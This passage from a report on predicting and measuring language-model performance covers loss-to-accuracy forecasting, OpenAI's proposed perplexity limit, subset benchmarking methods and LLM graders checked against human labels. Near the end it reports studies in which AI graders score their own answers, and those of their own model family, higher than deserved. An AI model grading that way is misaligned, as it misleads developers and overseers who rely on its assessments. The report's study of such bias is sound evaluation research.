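| 0.6 | 79.8% | 69.9% |

On curve 1, lowering the loss from 1.6 to 1.4 adds about 2 points of accuracy, while lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 adds 17. A steady fall in loss can therefore produce what looks like a sudden gain in ability. The two curves differ by less than a point at losses between 1.2 and 1.6, so a team whose small models all fall in that range could hardly tell them apart. At a loss of 0.6, the curves differ by 10 points.

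### The OLMo 2 ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They fitted the curves to a "ladder" of 16 smaller models. They trained four sizes of model, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models.

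The extrapolation was long, since the larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and both targets were trained on far more text per parameter than any ladder model. To get more data for the second step, the researchers also used about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They added one artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy because the fit sometimes failed when the small models had barely begun to do well on a task.

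| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
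| ARC Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The errors were about 2 points or less on the first four tests and averaged 6.9 points on the other four. The forecasts put the two models in the right order on every test except OpenBookQA, even where both forecasts were 10 points too low. This is weak evidence that the forecasts can rank models, because anyone would expect the larger model with more training data to do better.

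On both ARC tests, the errors in the two steps pushed the accuracy forecast in the same direction. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the predicted task loss was 9.4% too high, and the S-shaped curve gave an accuracy 5.5% too low even when given the true loss. Together, these errors made the final forecast 17.5% too low. As in the invented example, the small models' results did not reach far enough up the curve to show how steep it was.

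On Social IQa, the forecast loss for the 7-billion-parameter model was 4.3% too high, and the curve gave an accuracy 4.7% too high for the true loss. These errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast was only 2.0% off. A developer who checks only the final forecast could easily conclude that both steps work.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that developers can use large fluctuations in task loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model as a warning sign before they train the target. Across ten tests, the size of this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. The researchers had already left Winogrande and BoolQ out of their main forecasts because the ladder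 models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale.

They also tried using the loss on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, in place of the task loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. They kept the task loss mainly because it gave the best forecast for MMLU, the test they cared about most. The accurate MMLU forecast is therefore not a fully independent test of the method, since they used the target models' scores to help choose the main version.

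The forecasts also became much worse with a smaller ladder. When Bhagia and colleagues used only the smallest runs, with 0.1% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecast error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same models for longer.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The second step cannot work if every small model is guessing, because a flat line at 25% can't be used to predict when accuracy will start to rise or how fast. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if it is absent in small models and appears in larger ones.

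Whether an ability seems emergent can depend on how researchers ask a multiple-choice question. Bhagia and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the text of each option separately and took the most probable option as its answer. Scores in this format improve steadily from small models to large ones. Researchers can instead list all the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, but models only learn to answer this way at several billion parameters. On the same questions, a developer who used only the letter format would see no improvement for years and then a jump. Finer scores do not always remove such jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work in which some remained after researchers changed the metric.

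They also checked how accuracy changed as the loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study. After a simple transformation of the loss, accuracy followed a straight line on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, accuracy got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, or had no visible trend.

The 61% figure is not the failure rate of two-step forecasts, because a task with a sudden jump fails the straight-line test but might still fit an S-shaped curve if some of the small models are past the start of the rise. A task's trend can also depend on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two separate sets of experiments, and three showed different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set but improved smoothly in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in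 one set, apparently because the models' losses were too similar, and a clearer trend in the other, where the losses covered a wider range.

Developers have to establish whether performance is predictable for each task and each setup. The ladder study did this roughly by dropping two of its ten tasks at the start, so its average error covers only tasks that had already passed a first check.

### Equal loss and equal ability

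The OLMo ladder used the same mixture of training data as its targets. If the data changes, the relation between loss and accuracy can change too.

Lourie and colleagues give an example with models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. To compare such models fairly, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. When that text came from C4, the two groups of models had the same accuracy on HellaSwag at any given loss. When the text was code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching between these texts changed which training dataset looked better.

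Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of this form:

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E1)^κ + E2

E1 and E2 are the lowest losses achievable on the text and on the test after training on a given dataset, and K and κ are constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the model's size, its optimiser or the length of text it processes at once had almost no effect. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design that keeps a running summary of the text it has processed, also made little difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same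 training data and similar training losses will perform about equally well on tests, however they were built.

The two findings are compatible because Mayilvahanan and colleagues get their regular curves when the training data stays the same, while the reversals in Lourie and colleagues involve models trained on different data. The papers also measure performance differently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.28, so it answers correctly. If more training raises these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.40, the test loss improves but the model now answers incorrectly.

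One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve closely. So the evidence that equal training loss means equal test loss is stronger than the evidence that it means equal ability. The evidence also comes mostly from fairly small models, since those the researchers trained themselves had about 420 million parameters. A few published models did not fit the pattern, possibly because they share parameters between their first and last layers.

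### Scoring small models on other models' solutions

Small models that cannot solve a problem may still differ in the probability they assign to a correct solution. Two recent methods use these differences to get information from models that would score near zero on the task itself.

The first is rBridge, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. It addresses cases like MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. During one long training run, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems was mostly noise and drifted slightly downwards, while larger models' accuracy rose. rBridge uses a leading model to write out the reasoning for each problem, then measures the small model's loss on that reasoning. It gives more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned high probability, on the theory that these matter most for solving the problem.

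The text used to measure loss matters. Official answers to benchmark questions are often terse or oddly formatted, so a small model predicts them badly for reasons unrelated to the problem. Replacing them with written-out reasoning reduced the average loss by 74.7% across five benchmarks.

The researchers tested how well they could use a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of larger models on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and common sense.

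| Measure taken on the 1B model | Variation explained, 13B target | Average error, 13B target | Variation explained, 32B target | Average error, 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 3.7 points | 31% | 19.8 points |
| Loss on the reasoning, unweighted | 87% | 1.5 points | 82% | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 87% | 1.4 points | 83% | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement comes from using the reasoning text, and the weighting adds little.

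The large models already existed, so these results are not forecasts of an untrained model. The researchers compared the large models with the small one at 15 stages of training, between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion tokens. They fitted a curve to four fifths of these stages and tested it on the rest, so many of the test points lay between points used for the fit.

A second experiment was closer to real use. The researchers fitted the relation between a 1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset, then applied it unchanged to another. The forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model were within 1.5 points of the true scores on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, CommonsenseQA, the forecast was 54.3% and the true score was 44.6%, which fits the earlier finding that new training data can shift the relation. The forecasts still identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks,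 although the experiment compared only two.

The other method comes from Patel and colleagues, whose ranking of datasets appears in the previous section. They also feed solutions to a model, but they record more than its loss. At each token, they compute ten quantities, such as how uncertain the model is and whether the solution's next token is among its top five predictions. They average each quantity in eight ways, such as by giving rare tokens more weight, to get 80 metrics. Human experts could write the solutions, but in the tests on hard reasoning problems, three strong open models wrote them, and the researchers did not remove incorrect solutions.

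In one test, the researchers ranked 18 models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They learned how to combine the metrics from four benchmarks and tested the ranking on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The rBridge metric did poorly on this mixture of families, but its developers tested it on models that shared a design and training data. The best single metric chosen in the same way reached 0.54, so most of the success depends on having scores from other benchmarks to learn the combination.

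Patel and colleagues also used the new metrics from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's training to predict its accuracy on ten easier tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into the run. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they extrapolated from the loss and 5.5 from compute. But the new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. Their error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the loss, while on ARC Easy it was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss. These results come from a single training run, so it is not yet known whether the same curves hold from one model size to another.

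### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use *log-perplexity*, another name for the average loss per token, as a shared measure of how advanced their models are. OpenAI calculates it for its *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

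The company published values for its models since GPT-3.5, and Pachocki described what some of them could do.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
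| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | unknown |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. These differences look small for such large changes in ability.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a perplexity that none of their models will go below until the companies can understand and monitor them well enough. The agreement would define "well enough" in advance, for example as having a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He argues that benchmarks quickly become too easy, while perplexity has remained informative from one generation of models to the next.

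The published values have also started falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining can still improve.

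However, the steep line covers less than a year, and some of the pattern may come from the measurement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 800 on a text, the average loss per token is 0.80 with 1,000 tokens and 0.89 with 900. Without a correction, the values after the switch would look too high, and progress up to that point would look too slow. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

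### Objections to perplexity as a safety measure

The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still improved greatly, mostly because OpenAI trained them to reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning does not lower perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable by training the same base model further.

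Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Microsoft has reported a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave it access to the code sample. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting loss per byte of text, as Bhagia and colleagues do, instead of per token. That would remove most of the tokenizer's effect.

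It would not remove the effect of the training data. A company that trains on more code will probably get a lower loss on code without an equal gain in other abilities. Pachocki gives the reverse example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predict code worse than their general ability would suggest because of what they were trained on. The reversals that Lourie and colleagues found show that the choice of evaluation text can even change which of two models looks better. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right that the training data determines the relation between losses, a loss of 0.76 may correspond to different abilities at different companies, or at the same company before and after a large change in its data.

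Finally, OpenAI can forecast the loss but cannot reliably predict from it which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand, and says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI added the descriptions in the table after testing the models. Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time.

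Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason to have a limit. If companies cannot tell what a model with lower loss will be able to do, they can at least agree to stop and test carefully at certain values. This seems a reasonable argument for extra testing, but it doesn't establish where the limits should be. Equal steps in perplexity may also differ in importance. No one knows the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

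### Training compute as an alternative

Companies could also set limits on training compute, which they can calculate before training starts and which does not depend on a tokenizer or a sample of text. But the same amount of compute can produce different losses, depending on how a company divides it between parameters and data.

When Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss from compute alone, instead of from parameters and data separately, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. On the two ARC tests, however, predicting from compute alone was more accurate.

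A fixed limit on training compute would allow more and more capable models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 3 × 10^24 in two years.

Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR staff member speaking personally, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but Mowshowitz wrote that it had not named a specific alternative to perplexity.

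## Scoring a model on part of a benchmark

Running a whole benchmark can take a lot of computing time, even when the model already exists. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) mentions a 176-billion-parameter model that needed 4,200 GPU hours for one large collection of tests. Developers also want scores for many checkpoints and variants of the same model, so they often run only some of the questions. The target evaluation here is the score on the full benchmark, whether or not that benchmark measures the right ability or the grader marks every answer correctly.

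The simplest proxy is the average score on a random sample of questions. If the model's accuracy on the full benchmark is p and the sample has n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the estimate will be within about 8 points of the true score 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error is smaller if the sample is a large part of the benchmark, falling to 3.6 points for 100 questions out of 500.

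Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose their true scores are 81% and 79%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. With separate samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. A shared sample reduces it to 3.2 points because an easy sample raises both scores, but that is still larger than the 2-point gap.

These errors are large, but the formula doesn't depend on the kind of model being tested, so a random sample works as well for a model unlike any before it as for a slightly modified old one.

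### Learning from the answers of past models

Other methods try to estimate the full score more accurately from the same number of questions by using *source models*, past models whose answers to the whole benchmark are known. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides these methods into two stages: choosing the questions and predicting the full score from the answers.

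The Anchor Points method groups together questions that the same source models answered correctly. It keeps the most central question of each group and weights it by the group's size. For example, suppose 1,000 questions form groups of 600, 300 and 100. If a new model correctly answers the questions kept from the first and third groups but misses the one from the second, its estimated score is 70%.

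*Item response theory*, which comes from the design of school and psychological tests, uses a model of question difficulty instead. In a common version, which describes each question by two numbers, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Evaluators estimate a and b for every question from the source models' answers, so difficulty here depends on how models answered, not on how long a person would need. They then estimate the new model's θ from its answers on the subset and use the formula to calculate its chance of success on each remaining question. With a = 1 and θ = 1, that chance is 73% for a question with b = 0 and 27% for one with b = 2.

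A regression finds, without using the theory, the formula that best predicts the source models' full scores from their answers on the subset. The same formula is then applied to the new model's answers to estimate its full score.

### Why a new best model is hard to score

All these methods assume that the relations among questions will be the same for the new model as for the source models. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 500 algebra and 500 geometry questions. Every source model did about equally well on both, so the geometry questions seem redundant and the evaluators keep only algebra. Assume also that there is no sampling error, so the subset gives each model's exact algebra score.

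| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Full score | Predicted from algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past model 1 | 30% | 32% | 31% | 30.5% |
| Past model 2 | 45% | 43% | 44% | 45.0% |
| Past model 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 59.5% |
| New model | 90% | 66% | 78% | 88.5% |

The regression predicts every past model's score to within a point but overestimates the new model's by 10.5 points, perhaps because its developers trained it on a lot of algebra. Asking more algebra questions would not reduce this error. A random sample of 100 questions from the whole benchmark would have a standard error of about 4 points.

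Questions that every past model got wrong cause a different problem. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 200 like this. Past models' results on them are identical, so a clustering method puts them all in one group and keeps only one to represent the group. If a new model can solve half of the 200, they should add 10 percentage points to its score, but the one question kept will add either 20 points or none.

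### Familiar models and stronger ones

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Eighteen were language tests and the other was ImageNet, a set of 50,000 labelled photographs. For each benchmark, they had complete answers from 83 to 448 models. In the interpolation test, they picked three quarters of the models at random as source models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the extrapolation test, they used the weakest half as source models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new best model.

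The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Familiar models, 50 questions | Familiar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
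| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With familiar models, most methods beat the plain average, and a regression on randomly chosen questions was among the best. Searching 10,000 subsets improved it only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the prediction step rather than the choice of questions. With stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Quadrupling the number of questions lowered its error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of the error was systematic, as in the algebra example.

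Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average in both tests. It also starts from a random sample, but uses the source models' results to check whether that sample was unusually easy or hard. A regression on those results predicts the new model's result on every question. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model scores 80% on a sample of 50. If the regression predicts 75% on those 50 questions but only 70% on the rest, the sample was probably too easy, and AIPW lowers the estimate by 95% of the 5-point difference, to about 75%. If the source models' results don't help predict the new model's, the correction tends to be small and the estimate stays near the plain average.

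This protection limits the damage, but the gains are modest. For stronger models, AIPW reduced the error by about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. Doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 questions helped more, reducing the error from 4.6 to 3.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues' averages do not support their stronger claim that a random sample twice as large beats every other method even for familiar models. The plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, while the best regression had an error of 2.7 points with only 50 questions. The error was about the same for the regression with 100 questions and the plain average of 200.

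They also measured how often each new model agreed with the source models on individual questions, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their overall scores. For nearly every method except plain random sampling, errors tended to be larger for models that agreed less. The estimate for a weak model with unusual training could therefore also be inaccurate.

### Replies in 2026

Bowyer and colleagues agree that these methods are unsuitable for models much stronger than the source models, but note that developers often test models similar to ones they have already tested, such as checkpoints from a single training run. For this use, they chose questions one at a time with a standard statistical technique. It starts with the question that best predicts the full score, then adds questions that help predict the score but not one another's results. The regression also includes pairs of questions,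 since getting two particular questions right may be more informative than the two results taken separately.

With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, this combination had lower errors and ranked models better than the earlier methods on benchmarks whose answers are marked right or wrong. It did less well with only 15 source models, which provided too little data to identify the informative questions. The technique tends to select questions of medium difficulty, which is why Bowyer and colleagues warn against using it far outside the range of the source models. A much stronger model may answer every question in the subset correctly, so its score wouldn't show how much stronger it is. In their test on stronger models, a correction like AIPW worked best.

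Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic findings more directly in *BayesAME*. Their method chooses questions during the test. It groups questions on which the source models had identical results and starts by assuming that the new model will do about as well on each group as they did. After each answer, it revises its estimates for that group and similar groups, then picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score. The test stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a limit the user sets.

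The tests covered seven benchmarks and included an extrapolation test in which the ten best models were the targets. This test left out the next 20% of models to create a clear gap between the targets and the source models. BayesAME had the lowest error in nearly all the comparisons, for both familiar and stronger models, and clearly beat the plain average. Its advantage grew with the number of source models. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer also made the estimates much more accurate.

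Cordero Encinar and colleagues conclude that careful selection does beat random selection, but this holds only if the source models' results distinguish the questions well. When many questions have identical records, BayesAME reverts to random selection, because questions that look the same may differ in many ways that matter for the new model. With right-or-wrong marks and half of the available source models, it did so on three of the benchmarks in both tests, and on a fourth in the extrapolation test. Any improvement in those cases came from how it calculates the score. The results are therefore closer to those of Zhang and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest, since results with AIPW had already shown that a better calculation can help with stronger models.

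The stopping rule could also end an unusual model's test with an interval that is too narrow. In BayesAME's statistical model, the interval's width depends mainly on which questions the new model has answered, not on how surprising its answers were. Surprising answers affect the width only when the method re-estimates two constants that describe how closely groups of questions are related.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, choose questions without using models' past answers, which suits a new benchmark that few models have taken. They convert the text of each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then choose a subset so that every question in the benchmark is close in meaning to one in the subset. They tested the method with 18 leading models on 35 recent benchmarks containing more than 61,000 questions.

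| Selection method | Overall error, 80 questions | Overall error, 200 questions | Error by type of ability, 80 questions | Error by type of ability, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Similarity of text | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Hardest questions | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

These are relative errors, so 5% of a score of 60 is 3 points. The overall errors are smaller than the errors for separate abilities, such as coding or mathematics, because too high a score for one ability can offset too low a score for another. The errors for separate abilities are more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a model has improved at coding. Going from 80 to 200 questions did not make the text-based method more accurate for the overall score.

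Yao and colleagues also found that item response theory was unreliable with so few models. Fitting it to different groups of 12 models often gave different results about which questions were similar. On one benchmark, the correlation between the resulting similarities was only 0.30. Text does not have this problem because it is the same whichever models are tested. However, they used the scores of 12 models at a time to tune one setting of the text-based method, and they divided the models into groups without regard to strength. Their results therefore do not show how well the method works for a new best model, although the risk is smaller because it learns so little from old ones.

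*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the shortage of source models. It groups similar questions using the internal activity of ten source models, which contains more information than whether their answers were right or wrong. On school mathematics problems, 20 questions chosen this way gave an average error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.0 for random questions. With 50 questions, the difference was only half a point. Source and target models were again divided at random, so the method was tested on familiar kinds of model.

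### Predicting benchmarks that nobody has run

A developer could also skip whole benchmarks and estimate the model's scores on them from its scores on others. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this as the same problem as scoring a model from a few questions, and uses past responses even when the models answered different questions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, and their system, BenchPress, estimates the rest. It first puts percentages on a scale that stretches the two ends, so that a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 72%. It then predicts each score as

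overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets describe how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark usually are. The products of the model's two u values and the benchmark's two v values account for a model being better at some kinds of test than others.

Two such pairs gave the most accurate predictions of hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at sets of models that had all been scored on the same benchmarks, and found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. The larger factor was roughly general ability. This finding is weaker evidence than it seems because the sets were small. The set with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would completely explain any table of that size.

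When half of each model's scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Some of that error comes from the data, since different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points. BenchPress ordered 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart.

They also looked for a short list of benchmarks that could predict scores on the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Using these five reduced the median error to 3.9 points, and using a cheaper list reduced it to 4.6. But they chose each list using the same scores they used to measure its accuracy, and they say it should not be treated as a permanent recommendation.

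A stricter test used 27 newer models. For each one, BenchPress had only the scores of models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of the improvement comes from counting each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are automatically zero, so the median over all 30 is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores BenchPress had to predict.

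### Estimating which predictions to trust

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried to tell in advance which predictions would be accurate. Predictions were better when many models had taken the benchmark, when another benchmark gave closely related scores, and when the new model had many known scores and resembled a model already in the table. Having recent models in the table also helped. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference, so scores on a mathematics test can be predicted without scores from other mathematics tests.

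They used most of these signals to train a small model that estimates the size of BenchPress's error on each missing score. Another input is how much several other prediction methods disagree, since disagreement suggests that the data are consistent with more than one score. For the 20% of predictions with the smallest estimated errors, the median actual error was 1.8 points, rising to 2.5 for the top 40% and 3.1 for the top 60%. A developer could accept the predictions with the smallest estimated errors and run the benchmarks for the rest.

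This helps save money on routine tests, but a prediction with a low expected error is not always informative. Benchmarks on which models score alike are easier to predict, and the trust estimate takes this into account. An error of 2 points may be harmless on a test where scores range from 20% to 90%, but it could hide important differences on one where they range from 85% to 90%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the trust estimate on scores hidden at random from the same table, not on the newer models in their stricter test, so it may not be calibrated for those models. It can flag a model that has few known scores or no close match among earlier models. But if a new model resembles older ones on every benchmark it has taken and would differ on one it hasn't taken, the table can't reveal the difference, and the developer has to run that benchmark to find it.

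## Automated graders checked against human labels

A benchmark is easy to score when every question has an answer key, but translations, essays and medical advice have to be read and judged, and expert graders are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have a large language model (LLM) grade the answers, which is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. The model grades thousands of answers, and people grade a small random sample of them as a check. The target evaluation is the score that people would give if they graded every answer.

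The usual check is to measure how often the grader agrees with a person. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a person labelled 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The automated grader agreed with 98.0% of these labels on questions with one correct answer and 99.3% on questions with several. It was given the correct answers, which makes grading much easier. On MT-Bench, where a grader chooses the better of two chatbot answers, agreement with experts is about 85%.

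### High agreement and a wrong ranking

A grader's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its mistakes are too lenient or too harsh. A grader could agree with people on 88% of the answers from each of two models, yet overrate one model and underrate the other.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score from people | 64% | 68% |
| Answers wrongly passed | 10% | 2% |
| Answers wrongly failed | 2% | 10% |
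| Score from the grader | 72% | 60% |

A grader that disagrees with human labels on 12% of each model's answers can rank two models in the wrong order. It can score model X 12 points above model Y when Y is actually better by 4 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores differ by more than twice the disagreement rate, which is 24 points in this example. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require the grader to agree with people on more than 99% of each model's answers.

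A grader that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly if its mistakes don't depend on which model it is grading. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that had the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly but ranked the models much less accurately. Using its answers as the key changed the order of the ten best models a lot.

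A grader that makes mistakes can rank a weaker model above a stronger one, because a model loses marks wherever it is right and the grader is wrong. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 10 right and B gets 5. Their true scores are 90% and 85%. Marked against the grader's answers, A loses 10 points and B loses 5, so A scores 90% and B scores 95%.

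Many graders also favour particular models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT graders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than they deserved. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own family. Llama and Mistral graders did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *UDA* (2025), graders' ratings of their own answers to one set of questions ranged from 38% below to 90% above other graders' ratings of the same answers.

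In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every grader ranked its own answers higher than outside graders did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. The outside graders were also language models, so the comparison measures favouritism relative to other models, not how far each grader's rankings are from a doctor's.

### Correcting the score with a labelled sample

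Developers can use the human labels to correct the grader's score as well as to check it. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, after a paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and its basic formula is

corrected score = mean automated grade on all answers + mean of (human grade − automated grade) on the labelled answers

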